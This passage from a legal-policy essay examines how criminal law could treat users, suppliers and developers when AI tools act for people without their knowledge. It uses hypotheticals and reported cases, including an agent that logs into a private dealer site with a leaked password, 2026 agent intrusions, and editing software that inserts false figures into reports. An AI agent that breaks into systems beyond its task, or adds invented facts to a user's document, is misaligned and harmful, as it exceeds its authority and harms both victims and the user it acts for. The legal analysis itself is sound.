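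The second felony covers a person who builds, deploys or alters an AI system and then uses it to further a crime or an attempted crime. It also carries eight years, to be served before the sentence for the other crime. The provision specifies no intent. Michigan has a statute that supplies a mental state when a criminal law specifies none, but it does not apply to the penal code, where this bill would go. Walter would have to rely on the general presumption, and the prosecutor would cite *Dean*, because Walter had gone on to commit the fraud.

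He might still escape because he did not develop or modify the program, and "deploys" is undefined. It could mean putting a system into service for other people, as a company does, or simply turning it on. If it includes turning it on, an employee whose administrator had enabled the feature overnight would be safer than one who clicked "accept" on an update notice. (The third felony, with a four-year sentence, concerns people who supply AI systems and intend others to commit crimes with them.)

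H.R. 6306 will lapse in early January 2027, and the Michigan bill at the end of 2026, unless the legislatures enact them first.

### Federal sentencing guidelines

Both Congress and the U.S. Sentencing Commission can raise federal sentences for the use of AI. The Commission can do so by changing the guidelines, which judges must consider but have not had to follow since 2005. A judge usually decides whether a guideline increase applies, by a preponderance of the evidence, and *Apprendi* allows this as long as the sentence stays within the statutory maximum.

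In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. In a July 15 letter to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the Department of Justice recommended a broader increase, for any defendant who used AI to commit a crime, prepare for it or try to avoid arrest. The increase would apply to every kind of offense, whether or not the use was sophisticated or required special skill. The letter did not propose a definition of AI or a number of offense levels to add.

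Walter would meet this test in several ways. The mail program helped him write the emails, and if he used a navigation app to find a cabin to photograph, AI also helped him prepare. In the Gallup survey, almost everyone had used a common product with AI features in the past week, so an increase for any such use would not distinguish dangerous crimes from ordinary ones. In *How Harsher Penalties For AI Crimes May Work In Practice*, VonCannon (2024), a defense lawyer and former federal prosecutor, wondered how tenuous a connection with AI would have to be before prosecutors stopped asking for an increase.

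The word "used" might protect Walter a little. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a drunk-driving case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that using force against someone means actively employing it, not causing harm by accident. But Walter actively pressed the key, so he used the feature even if he did not know what it was. Some guidelines require no knowledge. For example, a defendant with a stolen gun gets a higher offense level even if he did not know it was stolen.

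VonCannon's example shows what a two-level increase can mean. Fraudsters in Hong Kong used fake video of a company's chief financial officer to steal more than $25 million. She calculates that an American judge would start from a range of 78 to 97 months for a first offender, and that an increase for "sophisticated means" would raise it to 97 to 121. (Wire fraud actually starts one level higher than she assumed, so the ranges would be 87 to 108 months and 108 to 135.)

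The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments Published December 2025* (2025) proposed a new definition of that increase, with two options. One would apply it to every kind of crime, and the other would keep it within the guidelines for fraud, tax crimes and money laundering. Both defined sophisticated means as committing or concealing a crime with "a greater level of complexity than typical for an offense of that nature", which a person could achieve by using "advanced or emerging technologies". The Commission was also considering whether to add a limit, such as "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users".

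With that limit, Walter would avoid the increase, because accepting suggestions from a mail program is what everyday users do. Without it, he could still argue that a lie sent by email is no more complex than a typical fraud. The increase can greatly lengthen a small offender's sentence because it can come with a minimum offense level of 12. Walter's $8,000 is below the $9,000 at which losses begin to raise the offense level under the guidelines as amended in 2026, so with no criminal record he would start with a range of zero to six months. With the increase, the range would be 10 to 16 months.

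The Commission also left open whether the defendant had to act intentionally. The existing fraud guideline requires that he "intentionally engaged in or caused" the sophisticated conduct. In the option for all crimes, the Commission put similar words in brackets, which mark text it might leave out.

Commentators disagreed about how widely the increase would apply under the new definition. Benesch, a law firm, thought the definition might narrow the increase by excluding modern but commonplace technology. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), welcomed the emphasis on crimes that are larger or harder to detect, but objected to the words about technology. The foundation argued that if the Commission meant AI, it should name AI and explain why AI makes a crime worse. Otherwise, it said, a future fraudster might get a longer sentence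 for driving a newly fuel-efficient car. Naming AI would not solve Walter's problem, since the usual definitions include his mail program. Explaining why AI matters would help more, because it would give judges a reason to exclude uses that added nothing to the crime.

The Commission adopted neither option. Its April 2026 amendments left out the change to sophisticated means, as Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reported. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026), which covers the cycle ending in May 2027, mentions neither AI nor sophisticated means, though the Commission may take up other issues that come to its attention. Prosecutors can still seek the existing increase for a fraud that used AI in an especially complex or intricate way, but they would have to show that the defendant intended the conduct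 that made it complex or intricate. Walter did nothing complex, and he did not know that his mail program had done more than correct his typing.

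## Alternatives to proving the user's state of mind

Leah asked her agent for a wholesale price, and it broke into a private dealer site. The charity worker sent the state agency a false attendance figure she had never seen. Neither had a guilty mind, yet the wholesaler and the agency were wronged. A prosecutor can look for a guilty mind at the company that supplied the software. A legislature can go further and have courts judge the user by what a reasonable person would have done, let them punish her without proof of fault, or create a new offense for AI.

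### The supplier behind an innocent user

The innocent agent rule in section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code* covers a guilty person who acts through an innocent one, as Saunders did with the poisoned apple, or through someone who is not legally responsible, such as a small child.

A defendant can be guilty even if events do not follow their plan. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael gave the woman looking after her baby a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and called it medicine. The woman thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder.

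A supplier of embedded AI could be guilty of a crime that an innocent user carries out. Suppose a company sells a text editor to charities, and a product manager notices that customers whose grants are renewed also renew their subscriptions. He sets the editor to add encouraging statistics, intending false figures to reach public agencies. A charity worker uses the editor and sends an agency the false 14 percent figure it added. She is innocent, but he is guilty of submitting the false statement. The advantage of this approach is that it keeps the mental state requirement and punishes the person who meets it.

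The closest real case is Practice Fusion, whose software doctors used to keep patient records. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, which had paid nearly $1 million for an alert that prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and offered treatment options that included opioids. According to the Justice Department, drug companies that sponsored such alerts helped decide when they appeared and sometimes drafted the wording. The alerts did not need AI, but a doctor who saw one was in much the same position as a user of embedded AI, because the screen did not show who had shaped the advice.

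Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with taking kickbacks and with conspiracy, and agreed to defer the prosecution. Federal law prohibits knowingly and willfully taking payment for recommending drugs that a public health program covers. The company could commit that crime without any doctor doing anything wrong, so prosecutors did not need the innocent agent rule.

The rule would have mattered only if prosecutors had tried to hold the company responsible for unlawful prescriptions. They would have had to show that particular prescriptions had no legitimate medical purpose and that the company knew or intended this. The company could have replied that it wanted more sales and expected doctors to prescribe properly. A legislature worried about suppliers manipulating users would probably do better to prohibit the payment or the manipulation than to rely on the user's offense.

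The main objection is that most suppliers have no such plan. When editing software makes up a number, it usually does so against its maker's wishes. But the maker may still know the error rate. If a tool handles a million documents a day and adds a false statement to one in 200, its maker can be practically certain that it adds about 5,000 false statements daily.

Simons argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowing one's activity will harm somebody is not normally as culpable as knowing that one's act will harm a particular person. A builder who puts up many skyscrapers can be almost sure that some worker will die, but we don't call him a murderer. I think Simons's argument holds for the editor's maker, who also expects users to read their reports. The maker could still be reckless if it kept selling a tool with a high error rate that it could cheaply reduce.

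It may also be unclear which supplier to look at. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility can be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customized an agent and the user who gave it the task. Each may have known only part of what went wrong.

### Objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the people and organizations that design, deploy and use AI programs should be held to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on the program's intention, people could escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing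 a human helper with software.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. He suggested taking the published accounts of OpenAI's intrusions that summer and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment containing a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

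The comparison is stronger for companies than for individuals. If the charity worker had asked a temp to polish her report, and the temp had made up the 14 percent, she would not be guilty of the temp's lie, so she gains no advantage by using software instead. But a company can be guilty through its employees. If an AI agent does the same work, there may be no guilty employee, and the company may escape liability.

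Courts could not easily close that gap by treating the agent as an employee. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was a tort. A court would first have to find that the software itself had acted wrongfully, which is difficult if it had no legal duty to break. Ayres and Balkin avoid some of this difficulty by looking for unreasonable conduct by the people behind the software.

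Gervais and Nay (2026) also look for fault in deployment. For Leah, that would mean examining what she did before the agent started, such as whether she limited the sites it could visit or gave it a way to ask her before logging in. This works fairly well for agents but badly for a clerk whose administrator switched on a rewriting tool overnight, because she deployed nothing. It might be fairer to ask whether the administrator should have tested the tool first.

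Ayres and Balkin discuss, among other standards, a presumption that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. American criminal courts cannot simply adopt it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the judge in a homicide trial had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The U.S. Supreme Court held the instruction unconstitutional because jurors might have thought it relieved the prosecution of proving intent.

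England tried a similar rule for murder. In 1960, the House of Lords held that it was enough if a reasonable person would have foreseen serious injury, in a case about a driver who had thrown off a policeman clinging to his car. Parliament abandoned this approach in 1967 and told courts to decide from all the evidence what the defendant himself had intended or foreseen.

A legislature can still openly create a negligence offense. Sending a false grant report through gross carelessness could be a minor crime, punished less severely than sending one knowingly. The main objection is that offices have no settled standard for checking AI edits, so the first defendants would learn only at trial what checking the law required. *Counterman* rules out negligence offenses for threats.

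### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the prosecution would only have to prove that Leah's agent entered the site, or that the charity worker's report was false. The British social scientist Barbara Wootton made a general case for strict liability in *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963). She argued that if criminal law exists to prevent harm, it makes little sense to ignore harm that people cause without meaning to. Courts could consider offenders' states of mind afterwards, when deciding what to do with them.

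American law accepts some strict liability for people who run businesses that can endanger the public. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a large supermarket chain. When inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, Park said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so. Someone who delegates work to an AI agent is a little like Park, but Park had received letters from inspectors about an earlier problem in another warehouse, and he had a staff he could direct.

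Krook suggests strict liability for AI risks that have become common knowledge. The argument has become stronger since the summer of 2026, when news of agents breaking into other people's systems became routine. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it, but that nobody can say so after several incidents.

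Kajunju's argument is about what companies actually knew, and companies that build agents do follow such news. Common knowledge is a weaker basis for punishing users. In the Pew survey, half of Americans had not heard a lot about AI. A rule based on common knowledge would treat all of them as knowing what most people know, so it could punish people who had missed the news. Even if Leah knows that agents sometimes break in, she knows little about the chance that hers will.

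One objection to punishing blameless people comes from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that it is unjust to punish a person who lacked the capacity or a fair opportunity to obey the law. A careful user who reads every report can still miss an invented figure that looks like one of her own.

The other part, about deterrence, is less one-sided. Suppose the fine for a false report is $1,000, one report in 200 contains a false statement, and officials detect one in ten. The expected fine for sending an unread report is then 50 cents. If Priya's time is worth $30 an hour, a ten-second look at marked changes costs her about eight cents and a full five-minute check costs $2.50. The fine would give her a reason to look at the marked changes, but not to do the full check. It would not affect a user who did not know that the software changed her text, since she would see no reason to look.

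A civil penalty could have the same effect on Priya without making her a criminal. The Model Penal Code takes a similar approach, mostly limiting strict liability to violations, which carry no prison sentence.

Canadian law takes a middle course. In *R v City of Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a city faced charges over pollution from a waste site run by its contractor. The Supreme Court of Canada held that for public welfare offenses, the prosecution need not prove a guilty mind, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. Under such a rule, Leah could show that she had limited her agent's access. But she would have to prove it, and ordinary users rarely keep records of their precautions.

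Ohm's proposals at the Senate hearing were narrower. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for AI developers and deployers where a cyber incident led to serious injury or death, and also suggested a right for victims to sue under the federal hacking statute. Strict liability suits compensation better than punishment, because a court can make a blameless company pay for an injury without calling it a wrongdoer.

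Europe is moving the same way in civil law. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies from December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault. It would not help the state agency that paid out on the 14 percent, because it covers harm to individuals, such as injury and property damage, but not a public body's financial loss.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

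Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would extend the federal hacking statute to operators and developers of AI agents. According to Hawley's press release, distributed by Targeted News Service, the aim is to make both groups liable for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, while LaCasse reports only plans to introduce it.

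They also differ on a point that decides whether Leah is guilty. There are three versions of what the operator must know or do:

- Mills describes liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. On this version, "knowingly" covers the running of the agent, and the recklessness is the agent's.
- A Taiwanese news report, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes liability for an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss.
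- Hawley himself spoke of making users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On this version, the recklessness has to be the user's own.

Suppose each of the three shop owners' agents broke into the dealer site, and the wholesaler spent money on an investigation, which counts as a loss. The versions then give these results:

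| User | Knowingly ran the agent | Knew the agent would recklessly cause a loss | Deployed the agent recklessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leah, who had no reason to expect a break-in | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Colin, whose agent had broken in twice in five searches | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
| Colin, if it had broken in 19 times in 20 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Bruno, who ordered the break-in | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

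The version in Mills is close to strict liability, since almost everyone who runs an agent knows they are running it. It also requires a court to decide whether software was reckless, although no court has found that a program can consciously disregard a risk. A judge would probably have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been reckless. Leah's agent would meet that test because it used a leaked password to enter a private site.

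A court might not accept that result even if the final text matched Mills's description. In *X-Citement Video*, the U.S. Supreme Court read "knowingly" more broadly than its natural reading to protect people whose conduct was otherwise innocent, and asking an agent for a price is innocent. A judge who did the same here would arrive at something close to the version in the Taiwanese report. The prosecution would reply that an operator who must know that damage will occur is at least as guilty as the hackers the statute already punishes, so the new offense would add very little.

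The word "knowingly" could also make a user's understanding of her software matter again. If "knowingly running an AI agent" means knowing that the program is an agent, a bookkeeper whose spreadsheet gained an agent in an update could deny knowing this. The prosecution would then have to show she understood that the feature took steps on its own.

Hawley's version seems the best of the three. It would cover Colin, whom the present statute probably misses, but not Leah. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, raises the main objection. He would not bring a charge under the present statute for intrusions like those at Hugging Face, but he told Johnson that amending it might not help either, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet part of this concern by punishing anyone who recklessly causes unauthorized access that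 does serious damage, whatever tool they used. That would cover Colin without having to define "AI agent", but it might also cover security researchers whose ordinary scanning programs stray.

The rule for developers is different. By Mills's account, a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. This is an objective standard, and after the disclosures of 2026 the large AI companies could hardly say they had no reason to know. According to the headline of Murphy's press release, developers who do not put safety first will face prison. That is a severe penalty for failing to take reasonable care, which is the usual test for damages. The Code would require at least a gross deviation from reasonable care. Like H.R. 6306, the bill will have to start again if it does not become law by early January 2027.

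### "The AI did it" as a defense in civil cases

California is one of two states that have dealt more directly with the excuse that an AI acted autonomously. Under its AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in a civil suit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, although Mills gives the date as January 1, 2027.

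Under the statute, the plaintiff still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still offer other defenses, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. If the wholesaler sued Leah in California, she could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but she could argue that she had been careful and that nobody in her position would have expected a break-in.

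Under section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code, a business that breaks a consumer protection law enforced by a state agency cannot defend itself on the ground that generative AI made the statement, did the act or helped with it. If a travel company's chatbot advertises a refund that does not exist, the company is responsible for the advertisement as if an employee had written it.

Copying these rules into criminal law would change little for an innocent user, because her defense does not depend on the software's autonomy. She could be convicted only if a legislature changed the mental state the offense requires. The rules are useful against a defendant who knew what the software was doing and hopes its autonomy will confuse the jury.

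### Immunity for the user of a self-driving car

The United Kingdom has gone in the opposite direction for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorized self-driving car is its "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offense through the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company that took responsibility for the system when the government authorized it. The company can be fined or lose its authorization, and it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information.

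Despite her immunity, she must stay fit to drive and remains responsible for such things as insurance. The car can also signal her to take over, and once the time allowed for this has run out, she is liable like any other driver. In the Dutch head-on crash, the driver was guilty because he had looked away from a road he was supposed to watch. In an authorized British car, he could lawfully have looked away until the car signaled him to take over.

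The best argument for immunity is that a passenger who has no task can't neglect one, and people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. Immunity also gives the company a strong reason to make the car safe, because the company can't blame the driver.

It would be hard to give the same immunity to users of office software. Parliament could do it for cars because a regulator tests them, a record shows when the system was on, and the car signals when the human has to take over. A word processor has no such signal, and its user is supposed to be involved throughout. Immunity for whatever a program wrote would also protect Ruth, who saw the false 14 in her insurance claim and sent it anyway. An agent that files a standard tax form by itself would be a better candidate for immunity, if a regulator had approved it and its supplier had agreed to take responsibility for its mistakes.

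### Whether disclosure would make knowledge easier to prove

Legislators could instead leave the mental-state requirements for crimes unchanged and make sure that users know more. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to inform users in two ways. AI systems that interact directly with people must be designed to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark their output as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect. Regulators can fine companies that do not comply, and Axios reports that enforcement has begun.

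The duty to inform suits chatbots better than a button in a word processor. The marking duty covers generated text but exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A tool that fixes commas is exempt, but one that adds "14 percent" has altered the meaning, and its supplier usually cannot tell in advance which edits will do so.

Even where the marking duty applies, it is aimed at detection, and the user may never see the mark. The marks would help most in establishing which words came from a machine, which courts often struggle to do. A prosecutor in Walter's case could use them to prove that his mail program had supplied part of the emails, and the charity worker could use them to prove that she had not written the 14 percent herself, but the marks would not show what the user knew in either case.

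A visible notice is more direct evidence of what a user knew, but only if people read it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters chose a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. A prosecutor who relied on a notice in a software update would have trouble convincing a juror who had clicked through many such notices that the defendant had read this one.

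Notices that interrupt people work better than passive ones. Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong tested browser warnings about fraudulent websites in *You've Been Warned* (2008). When a warning blocked the page until participants made a choice, 79 percent heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning, which required no choice. But fraud warnings appear rarely, whereas a notice that "this feature uses AI" would soon appear in almost every program, and people would probably learn to dismiss it.

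A general notice that software contains AI would help mainly in cases like Helen's certificate or Utah's aggravating factor, where the presence of AI itself matters. For most crimes, the user needs to know what the software did to the particular document. Editing software could show her a message such as "This edit added a number that was not in your draft" and leave the number out until she accepted it.

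Her acceptance would be good evidence that she had seen the figure, though not that she knew it was false. The message would also protect her by giving her a chance to catch the error before she sent it. It would lose much of its value if it appeared for every changed comma, so a legislature that required one should limit it to new facts, such as names, dates and amounts.
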